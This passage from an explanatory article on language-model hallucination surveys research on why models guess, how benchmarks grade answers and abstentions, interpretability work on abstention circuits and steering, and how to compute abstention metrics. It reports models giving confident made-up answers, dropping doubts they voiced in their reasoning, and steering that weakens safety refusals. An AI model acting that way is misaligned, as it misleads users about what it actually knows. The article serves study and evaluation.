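The full result, Theorem 3, says that with at least 99% probability

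err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections matter more than the slogan suggests. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a calibrated model, the guaranteed error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples, but only 7.7% for one million. For 10,000 examples the formula guarantees nothing. A companion result shows that the bound is nearly the best possible for large N. A calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest has an error rate of at most 20.1% in the 100-million case.

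Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a model from guessing. If 30% of the answers to birthday questions in that text are "I don't know", a calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday will also give that answer 30% of the time, and will make up a date the other 70%.

The theorem treats the correct answers as random and unrelated to each other. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but many rare facts are partly predictable. A person's name gives some clue to their nationality, so a guess about nationality would be right more often than a guess about a date. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. If they ask more often about obscure people, the error rate will be higher than the singleton rate implies.

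*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports this relationship with controlled simulations, in which hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse, the trade-off the theorem predicts.

### Errors about things that are not rare

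Rarity doesn't explain all false statements. Chatbots became known for inventing references to books and articles, but most publications appear many times, on their authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in this case is a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

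A poor model makes some errors unavoidable. For example, *trigram* models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. The correct completions of "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" are "her mind" and "his mind", but a trigram model gives the same answer to both because both prompts end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong on them at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

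In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Language models process text in fragments, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Reasoning helped because the task required a better procedure rather than new facts about the word, but it would not help a model produce an unlisted birthday.

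Reasoning can fix some confident errors, and a search engine can fix others by supplying published facts. When neither can provide a fact, the only correct response is to abstain, and post-training would have to teach models to do that.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the earlier cost rule with L = 0, so a guess never scores less than an abstention. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a given person's birthday, so a model that guessed 10,000 unknown birthdays would score about 27 points more than one that abstained.

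Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software problems and a failed fix scores the same as admitting it can't find one. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a partly made-up answer may score higher than an abstention.

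Some tests reward abstention. Stanford's HELM project, which runs one of the four leaderboards, also hosts a bias test in which the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. But the benchmarks in headlines and product announcements mostly measure accuracy.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, makes the effect visible because it grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted (Wei and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models from that year. The older, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

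The older model's accuracy is two points higher. The table gives both models' scores per 100 questions, with L points deducted for each wrong answer.

| Penalty L | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 | 0 |

The ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, because the newer model gives 2 fewer right answers but 49 fewer wrong ones. But at penalties of 1 and 3, both models score lower than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered (22 out of 48), and at a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

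A later test shows that the newer model, GPT-5-mini, had lower accuracy because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer the questions. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the same questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. They then told both models that only right answers earned credit and to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini stayed at about 20%.

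GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was correct. Abstaining had been the better choice on most of these questions, unless wrong answers carried almost no penalty.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues also propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. Under a *closed rubric*, the model gets only the question and has to infer how cautious to be. An open rubric lets it guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do. Developers can then test whether the model guesses less as the penalty rises.

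Their experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The method was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 the researchers gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

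For the open rubric, the researchers added a sentence saying that an abstention would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rewards create the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. The table gives the average score per question at penalties of 0 and 1, first without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
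|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, which is its score under a closed rubric with no penalty (L = 0). But it also cut the error rate, which is the difference between a model's closed scores at L = 0 and L = 1, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of these two models' errors.

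With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. Every score also rose slightly at L = 0, but the researchers used a different step there because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty. In that step the model picks the better of its two answers, so the gains come from having a second try and don't measure the effect of abstaining.

Telling the models the rule changed their behaviour even without a check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but they didn't abstain enough. With the rule alone, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right, even though the rule made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

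At higher penalties, the check helps some models more than others. Closed-rubric answers stay the same whatever the penalty, so the table's figures also give approximate closed-rubric scores at a penalty of L = 3. Without the check, these range from −0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.92 for Grok 4. With it, Gemini 3 Pro reaches about 0.34 and GPT-5 about 0, while Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 remain below zero. The check can't detect when two answers agree but are both wrong.

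### How much scoring explains

The theorems apply to models straight out of pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim that errors are inevitable afterwards. They note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI adds that recognizing a question as too hard can be easier than answering it. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The theorems therefore explain how guessing arises, but not why it survives post-training.

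Scoring is plausibly part of that explanation, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main part. Leaderboards affect models through developers, who choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores. OpenAI concedes that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". The open-rubric experiment shows which methods a given score would favour, but the researchers trained no models, so it can't show that a new scoring rule would lead to models that guess less. It also used a single set of questions. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which competes on the leaderboards they criticise. They are well placed to see the pressure to score well, but outside benchmarks may also be a convenient explanation for them.

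The models' results suggest that developers have some freedom to resist the pressure to maximise accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it abstained on half of SimpleQA and was less accurate than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions without being told the rule. Post-training rewards influence models more directly, and they can favour guessing even if no leaderboard does. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this explanation at least as well as it fits leaderboard pressure.

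Scores that penalise errors have also begun to spread. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an index on the same principle, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the index launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On a later version, Gemini 3 Pro had 56% accuracy and a score of 16, which implies that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55% accuracy and a score of 33, which implies about 22%. Google had cut wrong answers by almost half, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would have shown a slight decline. It is not known whether the index contributed to this change.

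Thomas Burns, a researcher at the German company Aleph Alpha, accepts the diagnosis but objects to the remedy. A penalty looks only at the answer a model gives, while Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, wants to score how the model divides its probability among all the options. Suppose that two models each give 40% to the right choice in a multiple-choice question. One puts 59% on wrong choices and 1% on "I don't know", and the other puts 21% on wrong choices and 39% on "I don't know". Both would answer correctly and get full marks, but the second is much less committed to falsehoods. Burns proposes the score

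(p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_idk),

where p_c is the probability of the right answer, P_W the total for wrong answers and p_idk the probability of "I don't know". The two models then get −0.19 and +0.12. Burns applied versions of this score to 12 benchmarks and six models, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

The score is useful for diagnosis, but training a model to maximise it would make little difference. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability q of being right, and the model puts a share k of its probability on "I don't know" and the rest on that answer. Its expected score is (1 − k)² × (2q − 1), which is highest at k = 0 if q is above 50% and at k = 1 if q is below 50%. The trained model would therefore either answer with full confidence or abstain completely, as it would under a penalty of 1. Computing the score also requires the model's probabilities, which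 many commercial services don't provide.

The *Nature* article doesn't reply to Burns, but it concedes a related point, that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which are often what a user needs. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that open rubrics are artificial, because real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to stop guessing only when a question states a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about the load limit of a lift will not mention that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model has to recognise the stakes from the question. Closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each subject could measure that ability, but someone would first have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

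## What happens inside a language model when it answers instead of abstaining

When a model invents a birthday, its internal activity may be no different from when it recalls a real one. In that case it has no basis for abstaining. Or its activity may differ without changing the answer. Researchers have found evidence of both failures. A developer may be able to fix the second failure with information already inside the model, but fixing the first requires new information, such as a search result.

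### Reading and altering internal activity

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every word fragment. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called *activations*, that match something a person can name. A *feature* is a pattern that becomes active for one concept, such as basketball. A *direction* is the difference between two averages. Researchers find one for abstention by averaging the activations over unanswerable questions and subtracting the average over answerable ones. They can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the question or answer from the activations.

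A pattern in the activations may not affect what the model writes, so researchers test for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction d to the activations h, giving h + m·d. If d matters for abstention, a positive m should make the model abstain more often and a negative m less often. Adding a random direction of the same length should do neither. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken individual features.

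### A default that familiar names suppress

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt, and checked these links by altering the original model.

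The researchers first asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The word "sport" had activated features that favour naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are on by default because they get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. This default probably comes from post-training. When the researchers removed the conversation format and had the model complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball".

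Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude said quite consistently that he plays chess, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

In the third kind of case, the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and Claude declined when the researchers turned those features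 down far enough. The circuit seems to use the name's familiarity as a shortcut, much as a vision system may use grass to recognise a cow, but familiarity is only a rough guide to whether the model can supply a particular fact.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025) had already found directions that mark whether a model recognises a name, so the evidence doesn't come only from Claude. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. To get an effect, they had to change features by much more than the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

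### Errors that resemble memories

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how often a model's internal activity when it gives a false answer resembles its activity when it recalls a fact. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual sentences to complete, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name. If blocking it strongly changed a wrong answer's probabilities, they called the error *associated*, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. An *unassociated* error hardly depends on the name, as when a model picks a city for someone it has no information about. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

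The researchers then tested existing methods of detecting errors, scoring each by *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). On LLaMA, the methods scored 0.86–0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48–0.69 for associated ones. After being trained to decline, the model declined 82% of the unassociated cases and 33% of the associated ones.

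Associated errors are the best evidence that a model can have no internal signal that it lacks the answer, although a better detector might still find one. They are also more common for subjects that users are likely to ask about. For the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were the kind that is hard to detect.

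A model that abstains may be reacting to something other than its own ignorance. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 153 obscure questions to Qwen3-1.7B, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answers were probably in its training data, but the model got about two-thirds of the questions wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year.

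Kazei also tested whether probes learn anything that can't be inferred from the question's wording. When predicting whether Qwen would answer these questions correctly, a probe beat the best prediction from the question alone by at most about 3 points. On two standard trivia sets, the advantage was 21–25 points for Llama 3.2 3B and less than half that for Qwen. Without this comparison, a probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Results for one model also may not hold for another of similar size.

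### Unsolvable problems that get an answer

The second failure, in which a model has a signal but doesn't act on it, is easier to study when the flaw is in the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave 1,000 unsolvable maths problems to five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One problem was to find the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which is never defined. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

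| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

In the last column, the models used up their limit of 10,000 word fragments, often while repeatedly reconsidering the same missing detail.

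The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly said "I don't know" at least once in 19–47% of the cases that ended in a made-up answer and 53–85% of those that reached no conclusion. But repeated interruptions gave them many chances to say it. In the cases that ended in a made-up answer, only 6–37% of interruptions produced "I don't know", compared with 70–87% in the cases that ended in abstention. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models explained the flaw correctly in 81–98% of the cases with made-up answers, but by then they had already been told that it was unanswerable.

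The probes provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, and by the end of the model's reasoning, most of the probes distinguished the two with over 80% accuracy. Part of this accuracy may come from the written reasoning, since the activations of a model that has just written "the value is missing" will reflect that sentence.

They then used the probe to trigger a prompt during reasoning. When the probe indicated an unsolvable problem, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if so. On a separate test, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by 1 to 1.5 points. Ending the reasoning early without the warning raised abstention in the Llama model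 to only 26% and produced more made-up answers. The probe's signal can therefore be used to increase abstention, but these models needed an explicit prompt to make use of it.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that settle whether it answers. They measured the decision just before the first word, using the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Their *commit-abstain margin* is

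Δ = (highest score of any word that starts an answer) − (highest score of any word that starts an abstention).

A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, meaning the leading answer word was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention word (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

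The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions: some with no definitive answer, some about a passage that lacks the answer, and some that need several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of them, and this share varied from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

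To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each *attention head*, which moves information between words, and each *MLP sublayer*, which processes the information at each word. They tuned the dials to widen the gap in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them first towards "on" and then towards "off". The components whose dials resisted the push form the circuit, a median of 5.2% of each model's components. Those that favour answering generally come earlier than those that favour abstaining. Even when a model eventually abstained, its margin rose towards answering through the first 80% or so of the layers and then dropped sharply.

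Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the late correction is too weak, but this is only part of the problem, because the models also declined answerable questions. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of declining answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing those components hardly changed how well the margin separated the two kinds of question. The components seem to make models more likely to decline questions in general, more than they detect unanswerable ones.

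A small network that received each component's contribution separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin, which loses information by adding the contributions into one number. A similar network given randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. Wrongly declined questions fell from 32% to 12.7%, which implies that wrongly answered ones fell only from about 30% to 25%.

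### Different reasons to abstain

A prompt can be ambiguous, require information the model lacks, or be a request for something harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these three reasons to abstain in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a reason to abstain. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that name, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. For missing information, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. They computed an abstention direction for each reason from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others.

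Steering along each direction in the middle layers changed how often Qwen abstained, while random directions had no clear effect. Before steering, Qwen answered an ambiguous question about a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance with a confident "1940". Adding the ambiguity direction changed the response to a question about which bill the user meant.

Subtracting one direction could also affect other kinds of abstention. Qwen originally said that it did not recall a film character whose name came from an existing dataset of made-up people and things. Subtracting the safety direction led it to name an actress in the role, who was also made up. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on unknown facts but hardly affected safety refusals. The directions overlap only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

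Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured an overlap of 0.70–0.79 between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety. They matched the two kinds of prompt by topic and kept only those that all six of their models declined, so the overlap may depend heavily on how researchers choose the prompts. Both results suggest that refusals for different reasons share some internal machinery, so a developer who steers a model to abstain less may also weaken its safety refusals.

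Steering can also produce responses that look like abstentions but make false claims. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, combined directions for missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises into one. Adding it made three models abstain on 88–93% of ordinary trivia questions they had previously answered. The steered Llama 3.1, when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, replied that there was no record of any such person. The correct answer is Cleopatra, so steering had replaced an answer with a false denial.

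In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, steering the activations along one direction made most wrong answers start like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations worked equally well. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact. In this model, at least, the direction controls how a reply begins rather than what the model knows.

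### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion, and found similar circuits. Their small network improved these two models' decisions by 6.3 points on new question sets, close to the 6.9-point average for all twelve models. Larger models in the same family also tended to have more informative margins. This suggests that frontier models also have internal signals of flawed questions, probably better ones. The inference does not extend to rare facts, because a larger model may have learned more of them and still fail to detect when it has mistaken an association for a fact.

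There is little direct evidence from commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024, and outside researchers cannot normally read the activations of the leading systems. The four commercial models in the SimpleQA experiment generally abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty for wrong answers, so some information about their uncertainty affects their answers. But the experiment cannot show whether the models lacked an internal signal of uncertainty when they made their remaining errors, or had one and failed to use it.

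## Measuring confident errors and missed abstentions

A developer who can't read a model's activations can still measure how often it guesses. The test needs ordinary questions that the model should answer, shifted ones (such as the same questions in slang, or familiar objects photographed at night), and ones that nobody could answer from the information given. The ordinary questions matter as much as the impossible ones, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect score on a test made up only of impossible questions.

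For each input, the tester records the answer, the system's confidence and whether it abstained. Errors and abstentions need separate scores because one reply can contain both. When Lim and colleagues steered Qwen 3.5 towards abstaining, it abstained in 88% of its replies, but in 60% it also attempted an answer.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which each question appears once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. The model can abstain in both versions. Since only one option changes, a difference in abstention between the versions can't come from the topic or wording of the question. The researchers asked eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 such questions, three times in each version.

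### Ten answers scored

Suppose a vet's practice tests a chatbot on ten questions. Five resemble its training data, two are shifted, and three are unanswerable, such as one asking for a drug dose without giving the dog's weight. The testers make the chatbot answer every question and state its confidence, so that they can try different thresholds afterwards. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the chatbot answered that question and those above it, and abstained on the rest.

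| Confidence | Question | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Familiar | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Familiar | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | Unanswerable | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 90% | Familiar | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 85% | Shifted | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | Familiar | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | Unanswerable | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 60% | Familiar | Right | 80% | 25% |
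| 55% | Shifted | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 40% | Unanswerable | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The last two columns give the points on the risk-coverage curve. A threshold of 80% confidence cuts selective risk from 40% to 17%. Raising the threshold to 95% increases selective risk, because the chatbot then withholds three correct answers but still gives its confident wrong answer.

The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. Here it is the average of the ten selective risks, 22%. Confidence figures unrelated to correctness would give 40% on average, the chatbot's overall error rate. A perfect ranking, with the four wrong answers at the bottom, would give 11%. A model can therefore get a low AURC by ranking its answers well or by making few errors.

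AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. There are 24 ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

To find the *false-positive rate at 95% recall*, the tester picks the highest threshold that lets through at least 95% of the right answers, then counts the wrong answers that also pass. With only six right answers, all six must pass, which puts the threshold at 60%. Two of the four wrong answers also pass, so the rate is 50%. In image tests, familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures replace right and wrong answers. Some researchers reverse the measure and count the familiar pictures that a system rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

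The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin b, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The six answers with at least 80% confidence average 91% confidence and 83% accuracy, a gap of 8 points. The other four average 56% confidence and 25% accuracy, a gap of 31 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 31, or about 17 points. Real tests use far more answers and usually 10 or 15 bins. The choice of bins affects the result because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

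Two other measures use the labels that mark questions as unanswerable. At the 80% threshold, the chatbot abstains on four questions, and two of them are unanswerable, so its *abstention precision* is 50%. It abstains on two of the three unanswerable questions, so its *abstention recall* is 67%. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, is 57%. *TIAR* (2026), which describes a method for training models to abstain, uses F1 as its main score.

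Precision counts the abstention at 55% confidence as a mistake because a better-informed system could have answered the question. But this chatbot would have got it wrong, so abstaining was the right choice. A tester who looks only at precision will mark a model down for abstaining on answerable questions that it would have got wrong.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

Researchers at Meta built *AbstentionBench* in 2025 from 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The benchmark includes the five kinds of unanswerable question described earlier and a sixth kind, questions that leave unclear what the user wants. The researchers made maths and science questions with missing details by deleting everything before the final question in word problems.

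The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Precision was generally high, so the models' usual error was answering when they should have abstained.

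To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Other developers had made the first model in each pair by training the second on written-out reasoning. After this training, abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in maths and science, which such training targets and where s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions. The models often invented the missing details. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers, as Liu and colleagues also found with unsolvable problems.

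The researchers suspect that the reward used in training discourages abstention. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for being right. If every problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for noticing that a question has none. Their best evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages, then fell in the third, which used this kind of reward. The exception was questions with missing background, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the training examples included too few such questions.

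A system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) describing when not to answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. But prompts can raise abstention indiscriminately. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports an experiment on open models in which the prompt stated how confident a model should be before answering. At a stated threshold of 75%, giving the models a format for abstaining raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A developer who adds such a prompt should therefore check how many answerable questions the model now declines.

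### Whether the finding still holds

Researchers outside the companies that make closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can't repeat the paired comparison on them, because the companies don't release the version from before reasoning training. These researchers can only change how long the model reasons, which gave mixed results with o1 in the original study.

Later evidence suggests that the 24% fall was not a general consequence of reasoning. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without a search tool, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B abstained correctly 53.3% of the time and the ordinary version 52.8%. With search, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its rate of correct abstention by only 1.2 percentage points.

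Low recall was more persistent than the effect of reasoning. Without search, the nine models abstained on 65% of questions with unknown answers and 70% of those with false premises, but on only 28% of those with missing or ambiguous details. The question about the dog's dose belongs to that last group, and users are quite likely to ask similar ones.

Models of 2026 vary widely on factual questions. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 4 Argon with high reasoning effort rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so a reasoning model can learn to abstain on facts it doesn't know. This result is only weak evidence of how models handle questions with missing details, because the test includes only questions that have definite answers.

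### Reading a hallucination rate

The test is AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis index mentioned earlier. Jackson, Keating and colleagues present it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) as a measure of both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. According to Artificial Analysis, a language-model agent wrote the first version's 6,000 questions, which covered six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

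Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, gives three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The *hallucination rate* is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

Correct answers don't appear in the denominator, so the rate describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. Readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. The difference, 37%, is the share of all questions that it answered wrongly. It failed to answer 43% correctly, so its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%. To convert in the other direction,

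wrong share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy) = 0.86 × 0.43 ≈ 37%.

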